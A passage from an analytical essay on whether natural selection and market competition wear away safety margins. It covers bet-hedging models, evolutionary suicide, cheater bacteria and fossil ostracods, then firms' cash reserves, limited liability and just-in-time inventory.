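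Most lines survived through a series of new mutations, each of which changed the colonies' appearance. In two lines, however, cells evolved that switched at random between having an outer capsule and lacking one. A single genotype could now form two kinds of colony, so some of its cells always passed the test. Both switching types lasted the remaining seven rounds of the experiment. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines, where the researchers always kept the original kind of colony.

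Beaumont and colleagues sequenced one of the switching types and found nine mutations, the last of which caused the switching. They then repeated one round of the experiment many times. Switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts that began with the type's immediate ancestor, but in none of 138 that began with the original strain. When they put the final mutation into the original strain, it caused switching but didn't help the bacteria grow. In the immediate ancestor it also increased growth, which allowed the new type to become common enough for the researchers to notice. So a lethal event can preserve a hedge, but only after the hedge has arisen and spread for other reasons.

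The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce a hedge against a shared danger, but weak evidence about rare dangers, because the catastrophe came at the end of every round. Starting each round from a single colony also protected the switching bacteria from competition with faster-growing bacteria that didn't switch, which, according to Beaumont and colleagues, would otherwise have eliminated them.

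### What happens between catastrophes

In an infinitely large population, evolution should favour the type with the highest geometric mean fitness, even if the catastrophe is very rare. Real populations can lose that type by chance during a long gap. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, worked out when hedging should evolve despite this. Let N be the population size, θ the rate per generation at which the rare environment occurs, and s the advantage of hedging when it does. For evolution to favour hedging by a ratio of at least R, the approximate requirements are

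sN > log(R) and θN > √R.

If N is 10,000 and R is 100, the advantage s only has to exceed about 0.0005, but the rare environment must occur at least once every 1,000 generations. The limit on θ doesn't depend on s, so an event that is too rare fails to meet it however deadly the event is. For a mammal with an effective population size of 20,000, the limit is one event in 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. For a bacterium with an effective population size of 100 million, it is one event in 10 million generations. The model simplifies how environments change and assumes that mutations are rare, so these figures indicate only the scale of the difference.

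An ability that slows growth can sometimes survive a long period without use because its last carriers take time to disappear. Wagner calculated that the ability of *E. coli* to use ribose would take 2,792 generations to decline from every cell to one in 30 million. If ribose became the only available food every 2,500 generations, the last few carriers could repopulate the culture. But Wagner assumed a lower mutation rate than the one measured in Lenski's experiment. With the measured rate, and if the ability slowed growth by 1.5%, the decline would take only about 1,500 generations, and the carriers would usually be gone before ribose became the only food.

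*Alternative responses to rare selection events* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) simulates this competition in birds that nest in reeds. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, while floods destroy lower ones. Floods reach 40% of the way up the reeds, and a nest just above that level loses 40% of its chicks to predators every year. A nest on the ground loses none to predators, but a flood that reaches it kills all its chicks. The simulated populations began with 5,000 birds and evolved for 2,000 generations.

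High nests evolved when floods were frequent and widespread and birds nested only a few times in their lives. In other conditions, birds generally evolved to nest on the ground. Geometric means explain most of this pattern. If birds nest once and each flood destroys 90% of the low nests, high nesting wins when floods come more often than about once in 4.5 years. If each flood destroys only half of the low nests, floods have to come in about three years out of four for high nesting to win. Nesting more times has a similar effect to smaller floods, because a bird that loses one nest can succeed with another.

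The simulations also produced many extinctions when floods hit every nest but came only about once in 20 years. Birds with high nests would have survived these floods, but mutants with low nests outcompeted them during the long gaps. The population thus adapted to the years without floods, and then a flood destroyed nearly all the nests at once.

### Outcompeting rivals and surviving

Geometric mean fitness helps predict which type will outnumber another, but it doesn't necessarily measure a population's chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) showed this in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* by simulating populations that began with 100 individuals and had no competitors. A specialist multiplied by either 1.0 or 0.6 each generation, with equal probability, while a hedger multiplied by about 0.8 every time.

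The hedger had the higher geometric mean, and more of its populations were alive during the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, more of the specialist's populations were alive, because a few had by chance had a long run of good years. This reversal is real but has little practical importance, because both types were shrinking quickly and about 99% of all the populations were already extinct.

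In another example from Okabe and colleagues, individuals divide their offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a poorer, stable one. Putting about 85% of offspring in the rich habitat gives the highest geometric mean fitness, and a similar division gave the populations a good chance of survival. Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean a useful guideline. The more serious problem is in small populations. In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) state the classical rule that bet-hedging should evolve if and only if it has the higher geometric mean fitness. Okabe and colleagues report that this group's work found the prediction can reverse in populations of around 100 when the difference in geometric means is about 0.01.

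Selection among whole populations might preserve protection that competition within each one removes. Wagner models many separate populations in which an event can kill every carrier of a type. In the long run, nearly all the surviving populations contain the protected type, even if protection reduces births. But this result describes only the survivors. Suppose such an event eliminates the unprotected type from a population once in 1,000 years on average, and the protected type once in 2,000 years, independently. If every population starts with both types, then after 10,000 years more than 99% of the surviving populations contain the protected type, but fewer than 1% of the original populations have survived. Selection by lethal events therefore favors the safer type only through the loss of a great many populations, and a species with only a few would probably lose them all.

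A shared catastrophe can even favour less durable animals. In *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories*, Martin and Steinsaltz (2026) model types that use resources equally efficiently but differ in how fast they breed and die. In a crowded population, random births and deaths tend to favour the slower type. A mass die-off leaves plenty of resources for the survivors, and the faster type takes more of them because it breeds sooner. More frequent or more severe catastrophes therefore favour the faster type. A population can respond to catastrophes by recovering quickly, without its members becoming better at surviving them.

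### Protection against common disturbances

Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, examined which dangers selection protects against when some are much more common than others. Highly optimized tolerance is their term for systems that design or evolution has made robust to common disturbances, but that are fragile to rare ones. The organisms in their model are 16-by-16 grids of squares, each either occupied or empty. A spark lands on one square, and if that square is occupied, the fire spreads to every occupied square connected to it. Fitness is the share of squares still occupied after the fire.

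Empty squares work as firebreaks. They are a safety margin because they limit the damage from a fire but leave less of the grid occupied when there is no fire. In the model, about 91% of sparks land in the upper-left quarter of the grid, and about one in 445 lands in the lower-right quarter.

Zhou and colleagues make two types of grid, "hares" and "tortoises", compete for 1,000 places. In each generation, they expose all the hares to the same single spark, but calculate the tortoises' fitness as an average over every possible spark, weighted by each spark's probability. Each grid leaves two offspring, sometimes with a square changed by mutation. A grid dies if the fire leaves less than 40% of it occupied.

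Both types evolved lines of firebreaks around the upper-left corner. The tortoises also kept a firebreak near the lower-right corner, while the hares lost theirs and filled the space. The hares were fitter in most generations and took nearly all the places. Then a rare spark landed in the lower right, burned most of each hare's grid and killed almost all the hares. The tortoises multiplied briefly until the hares recovered and displaced them again. The cycle continued only because the researchers reserved 50 places for each type. Without reserved places, one type took over early by luck, and if it was the hares, a rare spark eventually killed them all.

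The hares face a shared risk. The tortoises' fitness is close to the average for a large population in which each member has its own spark, so that the risks are independent. No living population has the tortoises' complete list of probabilities for shared disasters, so the model doesn't show that selection would produce tortoises when disasters are shared. It does show that a population can evolve elaborate protection against common dangers while losing protection against rare ones.

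Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with grids that faced single sparks, as the hares did, but mutated slowly. Slower evolution can preserve protection against rare events because a type has less chance to lose it between them. Haaland and Botero also conclude that faster evolution usually makes adapting to rare extremes harder, although larger mutations reduced extinctions in some of their simulations. This fits the margin-consumption thesis, which applies to capable optimizers. Some margins may survive in nature because selection works too slowly to remove them.

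### Events that selection cannot prepare for

Scott Alexander imagines a planet where solar flares kill animals without magnetic shields. Suppose the energy needed for a shield reduces reproduction by about 1%, and a flare kills all but one in 10,000 unshielded animals and no shielded ones. Even in an infinite population, shields win in the long run only if flares come at least once in about 930 generations. Alexander's flares come once in an eon, which is far too rare. In a finite population, the shielded animals might also disappear by chance before the next flare, even if flares are frequent enough to favor shields in the long run.

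Selection also can't respond to an event that kills every type equally, however often it happens, because the event doesn't change the proportions of the types. Wagner gives a meteor strike as an example of a risk so rare and severe that no adaptation to it is conceivable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rarity matters more than severity even for meteor strikes. Microbes deep in the Earth's crust may be largely unaffected by large impacts, but plants and animals on the surface could evolve into vulnerable forms because such impacts had become rare. Their suggestion is speculative and rests on a very simple model, but it agrees with the arithmetic of types A and B.

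A common danger can also become more intense than before. After 2,000 generations, Haaland and Botero changed the floods in their simulations. Populations with high nests were unaffected when floods became more frequent or more widespread, but were highly vulnerable when the water rose by another tenth of the height of the reeds. Their nests were just above the old flood level, because any extra height would have exposed more chicks to predators. If the flood level had varied in the past, the birds nested slightly higher, which gave them some protection against higher floods. Taleb suggests that organisms prepare for harms worse than any they have met, but the simulations support this only where past harms varied. This result follows largely from the model's assumptions, but it would apply to any population in which extra protection has a disadvantage and no past event has made it useful.

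Haaland and Botero apply the same reasoning to a lizard, the Turks and Caicos anole. After two record-breaking hurricanes, two populations of these lizards had larger toepads, which help them cling to branches in strong winds. Haaland and Botero predict that more frequent hurricanes will do the lizards little harm, but that much stronger ones could threaten them with extinction.

A population may keep its protection against a danger it no longer meets if that protection has acquired another use. Wagner describes some laboratory cultures of *E. coli* that kept a gene for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin for more than 10,000 generations without the drug. The gene originally slowed the bacteria's growth, but another mutation partly compensated for this, and after that, losing the gene was harmful. These bacteria would survive if streptomycin returned, but selection kept the gene because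 of its effect on growth without the drug.

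## When selection drives a population towards extinction

A spare kidney protects the animal that has it, but some safety margins protect a whole population. For predators, one such margin is the prey they leave alive to breed next year. A predator that spares prey goes hungry, while every rival in the area shares the benefit, so its restraint doesn't make its type more common. Fitness includes survival, but only how well a type's carriers survive compared with their rivals.

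*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) describes how selection can favour traits that don't benefit the population, which Darwin missed when he wrote that "natural selection acts solely by and for the good of each". Selection in a sparse population mostly makes organisms better at coping with their surroundings, but in a crowded one it also favours traits that help only against neighbours. Tall plants shade short ones, so height spreads, although a population of short plants would get just as much light and put fewer resources into stems. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, selection drives a viable population to extinction.

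### How a winning mutant can ruin its population

Parvinen and Dieckmann's first model has consumers that live on a single resource, as grazers live on grass. The resource reproduces poorly when it is sparse. Left alone, it settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if it falls below 0.125. A rare mutant that harvests with intensity s′ multiplies at the rate

r = es′N − m − kC,

where N is the density of the resource, C is the density of consumers, e is how efficiently they turn food into offspring, m is their death rate and k is the strength of direct competition between them. Extinction then follows in steps:

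1. A mutant harvests slightly harder than the rest. N and C are the same for every consumer, so the mutant has more offspring. With the model's numbers and an intensity of 3, harvesting 1% harder makes the mutant's line grow by about 1.8% per unit of time while the others hold steady.
2. The mutant's descendants replace the other consumers.
3. Everyone now harvests harder, and the resource becomes scarcer. All consumers are worse off, but any that ate less would have even fewer offspring.
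4. A new mutant that harvests harder still has the same advantage, and the cycle repeats.
5. Eventually the consumers take more than the resource can replace at any density. It collapses, and they starve.

At each intensity, the equations have a stable balance point, where the population stays, and an unstable one, which roughly marks the level below which the resource can't recover.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource at the stable point | Resource at the unstable point | Gap |
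|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The gap is the population's margin against collapse. A consumer that leaves food uneaten reproduces less and gains no advantage over its rivals, so under the first-order rule the best amount of restraint is zero. Selection closes the gap as each successful mutant spreads. When the two points meet, the population crashes from a previously stable density instead of declining gradually.

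In the model, harvesting harder has no drawback for the individual. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that such a drawback is the simplest thing that could prevent evolutionary suicide. If foraging exposed an animal to predators, for example, selection might stop favoring harder harvesting at an intensity the resource could bear. But it would stop where the extra food no longer made up for the extra danger to the individual, and that point may not come before the collapse.

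### When selection always raises the same quantity

Earlier models of evolutionary suicide had given the impression that it requires a kind of selection with no consistent direction of improvement. In those models, no single measure of fitness rises throughout, because each new type changes the conditions that decide which type does best next. Parvinen and Dieckmann showed that a population can also destroy itself under optimizing selection, which always increases the same quantity. Their simplest example follows a population from one generation to the next:

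Nₜ₊₁ = sNₜ²e^(−Nₜ).

Each individual leaves sNe^(−N) offspring, where s is its growth rate and N is the population size. The factor N accounts for the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, and e^(−N) accounts for crowding, which reduces breeding. At every population size, an individual with a growth rate of 20 leaves 20/19 times as many offspring as one with a growth rate of 19, so selection always raises s.

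A population of 2 units with a growth rate, s, of 19 grows to 10.3 in the next generation and then crashes to 0.069. It survives because it needs only 0.056 to recover. If s is 20, the same population grows to 10.8 and then crashes to 0.047, which is below the 0.053 it now needs, so it dies out. The highest growth rate it can survive is about 19.63. Individuals with a rate of 20 reproduce more than those with a lower rate under all conditions, but a population made up of them dies out.

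The harvesting model gives a similar result when consumers don't compete directly (k = 0). Selection then always raises harvesting intensity, and the type that can live on the least food wins. The numbers of consumers and resource begin to swing in widening cycles, until one swing takes the resource too low to recover. The collapse happens at an intensity of about 0.224, when the balance point is still at half the resource's natural density, so a manager who watched only for a steady decline would get no warning.

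*Evolution by natural selection to extinction* (Parvinen, 2016) describes a related model in which even selection for eggs that survive better can lead to chaotic swings in population size and then to extinction.

It is unclear how often real populations meet these conditions. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* describes a model in which evolution generally stabilized population size and only occasionally caused extinction. The review *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* calls the extinction scenarios hypothetical.

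### Bacteria that destroy their own populations

The most direct evidence comes from the laboratory. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live on gelatin, but it must first release enzymes that break the protein into pieces small enough to absorb. The pieces float freely, so neighbouring cells can eat them too. Mutants that biologists call cheaters save energy by making no enzymes, and they can still eat as long as enough other cells make them.

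Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew the bacteria in a chemostat, a stirred vessel with a steady inflow of food and outflow of culture. Cells that divide too slowly wash out, so a population can disappear, whereas in an ordinary flask cheaters can only halt its growth. Two cultures of enzyme producers held a steady density over eight days. The researchers also started four cultures with 10% cheaters. In three of them, the cheaters' share rose to about 80% before the culture fell below the density the instruments could detect. The fourth fell to about a sixth of the density of the producers growing alone.

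*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* explains the collapse with a mathematical model. Cheaters always increase relative to producers, because both eat the same food but only the producers use resources to make the enzymes. The cheaters seem to be taking over at first, but eventually there are too few producers to feed either type, and both die out. In the model, even a tiny number of cheaters causes this collapse.

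The enzymes are a necessity and not a margin, so this outcome is harsher than the margin-consumption thesis predicts. The experiment shows that cheaters can destroy a population, but not that they often do so in nature, because Lynn and colleagues added the cheaters themselves and stirring gave every cell equal access to the food. Cheaters also arise on their own. By the end of the experiment, 3% and 5% of the cells in the two producer-only cultures had stopped making enzymes, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would have ruined those cultures too.

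Results with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* are more varied. When these bacteria starve, they exchange chemical signals, gather into mounds and turn some of their cells into tough spores. Cheaters fail to make a necessary signal but form more than their share of spores when mixed with normal cells. In *MyxoEE-2*, an experiment of 2001–2002, Fiegna and Velicer mixed three kinds of cheater with normal cells in proportions from 1% to 99%, then put the mixtures through five rounds of growth and starvation. Some cheaters coexisted with the normal cells. Others caused population crashes that could eliminate the cheaters while normal cells survived. One cheater mutated into a new cooperator that its parent strain could not exploit, which shows that a chance mutation can rescue a population.

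Chance can also protect cooperation in small populations. In the soil model of *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, selection in a large population at a single isolated site always reduces enzyme production until the microbes die out. In a smaller population, cheaters sometimes disappear by chance before they can spread. Selection is weaker in small populations, so more cooperation survives, as does more surplus DNA.

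### Costly males and the extinction of species

Males often devote a lot of their resources to competing for mates or fertilizations. A male that devotes more may father more young, but the population has fewer resources left for everything else. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, tested whether species whose males devote more die out sooner. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with two-part shells. In the group studied, males have longer shells than females, apparently to make room for very large sexual organs, so biologists can tell the sexes apart even in fossils.

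The study covered 93 species that lived in what is now eastern Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. A species can vanish from the rocks because it died out or because no fossils of it formed, so the researchers used a statistical method that estimates the probability of each. The predicted extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the greatest apparent male investment and 0.06 for those with the least, which correspond to expected species lifespans of 1.6 and 15.5 million years. The researchers compared 576 models, and those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3% of the statistical support. The pattern remained after they allowed for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, and records from Alabama gave similar results.

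This is a strong association, but it doesn't prove that male competition caused the extinctions. Species with costly males could have shared some other weakness. The measure of male investment is also uncertain. *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism in Cyprideis* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of three living species, found that males with larger sexual organs had larger shells, but not more elongated ones. In the fossils, elongation was the more consistent predictor of extinction. Because the study compared individuals within species, elongation could still reflect male investment when species are compared with each other, but nobody has confirmed this.

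Even if male investment was the cause, it may have acted by making species less able to cope with a changing climate or a new predator. The species would then have lost a safety margin before an outside shock drove them extinct, which is not evolutionary suicide in the strict sense. In theory, sexual selection can also have the opposite effect, because competition for mates can weed out harmful mutations and speed up adaptation. Some but not all laboratory populations have adapted better under sexual selection.

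Swallows show a similar association on a much smaller scale. Hasegawa and Arai (2017), in *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk*, examined 72 species and found that males and females have visibly different plumage in four of the five that are threatened. The odds of being threatened were about 18 times as high for species with this difference, but with so few threatened species the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 130. A plausible reason is that long tails make flying harder, and a swallow that can't catch insects in a storm can't shed its tail until it next moults. But "threatened" status is only a forecast of extinction, and an earlier study across birds in general found no link between such plumage and risk. Hasegawa and Arai acknowledge that their data can't separate the possible causes.

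### Competition between groups and species

Careful populations might replace reckless ones that die out, but selection within a population can favor individuals that breed without restraint. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* reports that several biologists before 1966 believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex explains the problem with this idea using foxes and rabbits. Foxes that breed without restraint leave more descendants than foxes that hold back, so the population grows until the rabbits run out and most of the foxes starve. The essay also describes an experiment in which researchers tried to breed insects that had fewer young by destroying groups that grew too large and rewarding those that stayed small. The insects evolved to eat each other's young instead.

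Alexander's main exception is the body. A cell that divides as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbours, and the result is cancer. Bodies resist this with cells that destroy themselves when they malfunction, an immune system that kills tumour cells, and limits on how often a cell can divide. These defences could evolve because a body's cells share one genome, and genomes that control their cells well leave more offspring. Foxes share no set of rules that evolves as a unit. This is why Alexander calls slack, or freedom from all-out competition, a group selection problem. A species might do better with more slack, but an individual that competed less would lose.

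Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, expresses the balance in a formula. Let x be the effort an individual puts into beating its neighbours and y the average effort in its group. Fitness is

w = (x/y)(1 − y)^s.

The first factor is the individual's share of its group's success. The second is the success of the group, which falls as its members put more into fighting each other. The exponent s is how often groups compete relative to individuals. Let r be the fraction of all the variation in effort that lies between groups. At the level z that selection favours, the gain from beating neighbours equals the loss from weakening the group:

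(1 − r)/z = rs/(1 − z), which gives z = (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs).

Almost all the genetic variation among the cells of healthy bodies is between bodies rather than within them, so r is close to 1 and z is close to zero. The cells cooperate, and the body can maintain a spare kidney. A stirred chemostat is a single group, so r is zero, z is 1, and cheaters outcompete cooperators.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how often groups compete. If groups compete as often as individuals and half of the variation is between groups, z is 0.5. If groups compete only a hundredth as often, z rises to 0.99. At that rate, z would return to 0.5 only if 99% of the variation were between groups. This is the main reason to think that selection between groups is usually weak. *The Meaning of Death* gives the mainstream view that groups adapt only in exceptional circumstances, because competition among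 individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation.

Differences between groups also tend to disappear. Frank describes viruses that multiply for many generations inside each host. Even if a single strain starts the infection, so that r is 1 at first, faster-growing mutants arise and take over in one host after another. Soon most hosts carry similarly aggressive viruses, so selection between hosts has few restrained populations left to favour.

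Selection between species is also much slower than selection among individuals. If an ostracod generation lasts a year, even the most extinction-prone species in the Mississippi study would go through about 1.6 million rounds of selection among individuals before dying out. Selection between species can still matter for traits that seldom change within a species. An animal that reproduces without sex may leave more offspring in the short run, but its descendants may be more likely to die out. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists asexual reproduction in animals and self-fertilization in plants among the traits that selection may favour in individuals even though they raise a species' risk of extinction. If sexual species rarely become asexual, extinction can remove asexual lineages faster than new ones arise. This is a possible mechanism for Vardi's claim that sex exists for long-term survival,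 though it works by eliminating lineages and not by foresight.

Turchin, in *For the Good of the Species*, interprets the ostracod study as showing that competition within each species pushes male investment up, and that extinction removes the species where it goes too far. Martins and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and their later work is only partly consistent with it. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, found fewer species with very high male investment after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Most of the change came from evolution within surviving genera rather than the loss of whole genera. Extinction could still have removed high-investment species within those genera, but selection among individuals may also have reduced male investment once conditions changed.

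### The lineages that lasted

Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest several reasons why life persists if selection so often favours recklessness. Harvesting or breeding faster may have drawbacks for the individual, relatives may live close together and so gain from restraint, or females may evolve resistance to males that harm them. They also suggest that evolutionary suicide may in fact be common. The fossil record contains an enormous number of extinct species, and it is difficult to tell whether their own evolution or something else caused their extinction.

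Living species are therefore a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 lineages keep some margin and die out at the lowest rate in the ostracod study, while another 1,000 lose it and die out at the highest rate. After five million years, about 741 of the first group and 41 of the second remain. A biologist who examined only the survivors would find the margin in 95% of them and might conclude that selection reliably preserves it, although half of the original lineages had lost it. The size of this bias is unknown, because nobody knows how many lineages lost such margins or how much faster they died out as a result.

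The bias matters less for safety margins in kidneys and bones, which benefit the individuals that have them, so selection can act on them in every generation. It matters most for margins that protect only the population, and for these biology supports the margin-consumption thesis. An individual that maintains such a margin leaves fewer offspring than rivals that don't, so selection within the population tends to use the margin up. Competition between groups can preserve it, but only if groups differ enough and replace one another often enough to outweigh selection within them.

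## Whether competition selects firms that keep margins

A cash reserve protects the firm that holds it, so competition between firms might preserve reserves as selection among animals preserves spare kidneys. Lehman and colleagues group market competition with evolution, and Gwern Branwen likens bankruptcy to death. If the comparison holds, the three proposed differences don't separate firms from organisms. Firms would form a varied population, bankruptcy would directly eliminate those that took fatal risks, and a firm would have to survive to keep earning profits.

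### Imitation in place of inheritance

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Armen Alchian (1950), works out the comparison in detail. When the future is uncertain, each decision has a range of possible results, so managers can't simply choose the decision with the highest profit. Firms that make money still continue and those that lose it disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

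In Alchian's account, a firm needs a positive profit, which may be well below the highest possible one. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He wrote that a business whose behaviour is consistent with maximizing returns will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses tend to lose resources (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). Friedman's claim implies that a reserve that lowers expected profit should disappear, whereas in Alchian's account it can last as long as the firm still makes money.

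Alchian also compared innovation to mutation, positive profit to natural selection, and imitation to heredity. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. A firm can sell its spare stock within a year of seeing a rival do so, whereas an animal can't lose a kidney by imitating its neighbours. Suppose that 1,000 firms keep a reserve against a disaster that comes every 30 years, and that each year a fifth of the firms that still have a reserve drop it to copy a leaner rival. When the disaster arrives, about one firm still has its reserve. Dropping reserves can spread this way without any firm going bankrupt, and it leaves nearly all of them exposed to the same disaster.

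Survival is also poor evidence that a firm's practices are sound. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. A firm that has lasted a century without a reserve may also have survived by luck.

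The economist Edith Penrose rejected the whole analogy in 1952. The historian Clement Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that she held an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them with intentions. She also objected that talk of natural selection makes the growth of firms look inevitable and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. Later in life, she became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

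Because managers act intentionally, they can either build or remove margins against rare disasters. They can read about an earthquake abroad and build a reserve against a danger their own industry has never faced, which natural selection can't do. They can also quickly remove a reserve because it hasn't earned anything for 20 years.

### Which firms outlast the others

Later economists modelled whether competition favours firms that maximize profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that it may not when firms are large enough to affect one another's prices. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year, and one floods the market, cutting its own profit to $8 million and its rival's to $5 million. The aggressive firm is now more likely to fail than before, but less likely to fail than its rival. A firm needs spare capacity to flood a market and cash to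 survive the low prices that follow, so competition could favour firms that keep these margins. The margins would then persist because they help firms harm their rivals, and wouldn't be evidence that firms prepare for disasters.

Blume and Easley examined two kinds of market. In the first, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, and those that maximize profit eventually displace less profitable firms whose owners are equally patient. But a less profitable firm can outlast a more profitable one if its owner is more patient. An owner who values next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, and whose firm earns 4.2% a year, will outlast one who values it at 94% and whose firm earns 5%, because the second owner takes too much money out of the business.

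In the second kind of market, outside investors decide which firms to fund. If they all forecast correctly, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so there are no such firms for selection to remove. If they disagree, investors with mistaken forecasts can grow richer and keep such firms going indefinitely. A reserve may then last because investors like it, whether or not it is useful. Blume and Easley's first model has no random losses, so it can't show how competition affects a reserve held against such losses.

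Random losses are central to the model of Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. A firm starts with capital y, earns an average of m a year with variance s, and pays its owners w a year. It fails when its capital reaches zero. If m is greater than w, the probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

For example, a firm might have $50 million of capital and earn an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so s is 400. It has a 71% chance of lasting forever if it pays out $5 million a year, and a 39% chance if it pays out $8 million. If it pays out the full $10 million, the chance is zero, because its capital doesn't grow on average and a run of losses will eventually exhaust it.

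Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of everything the firm will ever pay out, with later payments discounted. Owners who maximize this leave earnings in the firm until its capital reaches a certain level, b*, and then take out everything above that. Each extra dollar of capital makes failure less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. At b*, as the first-order rule requires, a dollar is worth the same to the owners inside the firm as outside. Since capital never rises above b*, a run of losses can always wipe it out, and over unlimited time such a run is certain.

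The owners still keep a large margin. At a discount rate of 5% a year, b* for the firm in the example is about $84 million, more than eight years of average earnings, and the firm lasts 116 years on average. At a discount rate of 10%, b* falls to $57 million and the average life to 27 years.

Other firms pay out less, let their capital grow without limit, and have some chance of surviving forever. Eventually, nearly all the survivors are therefore firms that did not maximize profit, even if new profit-maximizers keep entering the market. This requires investors to fund firms that do not maximize profit. They will do so if the best firms can earn more than the going rate of return, because those firms can then retain capital and still pay investors enough. In Dutta and Radner's analysis, this condition fails if rivals can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

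In this model, competition favours larger reserves than owners would choose for profit alone, which supports the comparison with organisms, but the effect is very slow. If profit-maximizing firms last a century, managers can copy one another many times before bankruptcy eliminates many of the firms. Dutta and Radner also acknowledge that shareholders may take over a firm that accumulates too much, and that the threat of a takeover may be enough to limit its reserves. Earnings in the model change continuously, so a firm can have a run of bad luck but not a sudden, extreme loss.

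Survival matters to a firm that maximizes profit, because a bankrupt firm earns its owners nothing further. But it matters less when future profits are discounted. At 5% a year, a dollar due in 50 years is worth about 9 cents today, and at 10% it is worth less than 1 cent. Fitness in a population of steady size includes no such discount.

### When owners gain by removing a safeguard

Bankruptcy is much milder than death for the people who decide how much margin a firm keeps. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, and others bear any further losses.

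Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and debts of $80 million, so its owners' equity is $20 million. Each year, the firm has a 2% chance of a disaster that would destroy $90 million, unless it spends $1 million on a safeguard that prevents it. If the owners drop the safeguard, they pay themselves the $1 million at the start of the year.

| Expected yearly cost | With the safeguard | Without it |
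|---|---|---|
| To the owners | $1.0 million | $0.4 million |
| To the creditors | 0 | $1.4 million |
| Total | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The safeguard saves more than it costs, but the owners gain $0.6 million a year by removing it because they bear only the first $20 million of the loss. They would keep it only if the chance of disaster were above 5% a year. Counting everyone's losses, it is worthwhile above about 1.1%. Between those two rates, or from about one disaster every 90 years to one every 20, the owners gain by removing a worthwhile safeguard.

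If the danger were instead a 12% yearly chance of losing $15 million, the total expected loss would still be $1.8 million, but the owners would bear all of it and would pay for the safeguard. Bankruptcy law thus leaves owners with a full incentive to prevent ordinary losses but a weak one to prevent rare, very large losses.

Lenders can correct this if they see what the owners are doing. They might write the safeguard into the loan contract, or charge $1.4 million a year more in interest if the firm lacks it, which would leave the owners $0.8 million worse off without it. Neither works if the owners can drop the safeguard unnoticed after borrowing. Lenders also can't protect people who have no contract with the firm. If $50 million of the damage fell on uncompensated neighbours, the lenders would risk losing only $20 million and ask for only $0.4 million more, so the owners would again gain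 by removing the safeguard.

Governments weaken the incentive further when they rescue firms, as they did with large banks in 2008 and airlines in 2020. Creditors who expect the state to repay them have no reason to charge for the risk. A rescue is also more likely when many firms are in trouble at once, because a government can let one bank close but not the whole banking system. A firm may therefore be more likely to survive if it gets into trouble along with its rivals than if it does so alone. Among organisms, by contrast, shared disasters most sharply lower the geometric mean fitness of an unprotected type.

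A manager who removes a safeguard has probably left the firm by the time the safeguard is needed. If the disaster it guards against has a 2% chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has only about a 10% chance of being there when it happens. About 90% of such managers leave with a record of higher profits, which the next firm may see as a reason to hire them.

### What happened to firms with less stock

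Many manufacturers have reduced their stocks through just-in-time production, in which a firm orders small quantities shortly before it needs them. According to *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023), up to 70% of manufacturers have reportedly adopted the method, and it has contributed to a fall of about 20% in American inventories relative to sales since 1970.

Ortiz used data from 1971 to 2019 to compare about 185 listed American manufacturers that adopted just-in-time production with others that did not. After adoption, a firm's inventories fell by about 13% relative to sales, while sales rose by 9% and sales per worker by 7.5%. Adopters also had steadier sales and employment. Successful firms are more likely to adopt the method, which may explain part of these results.

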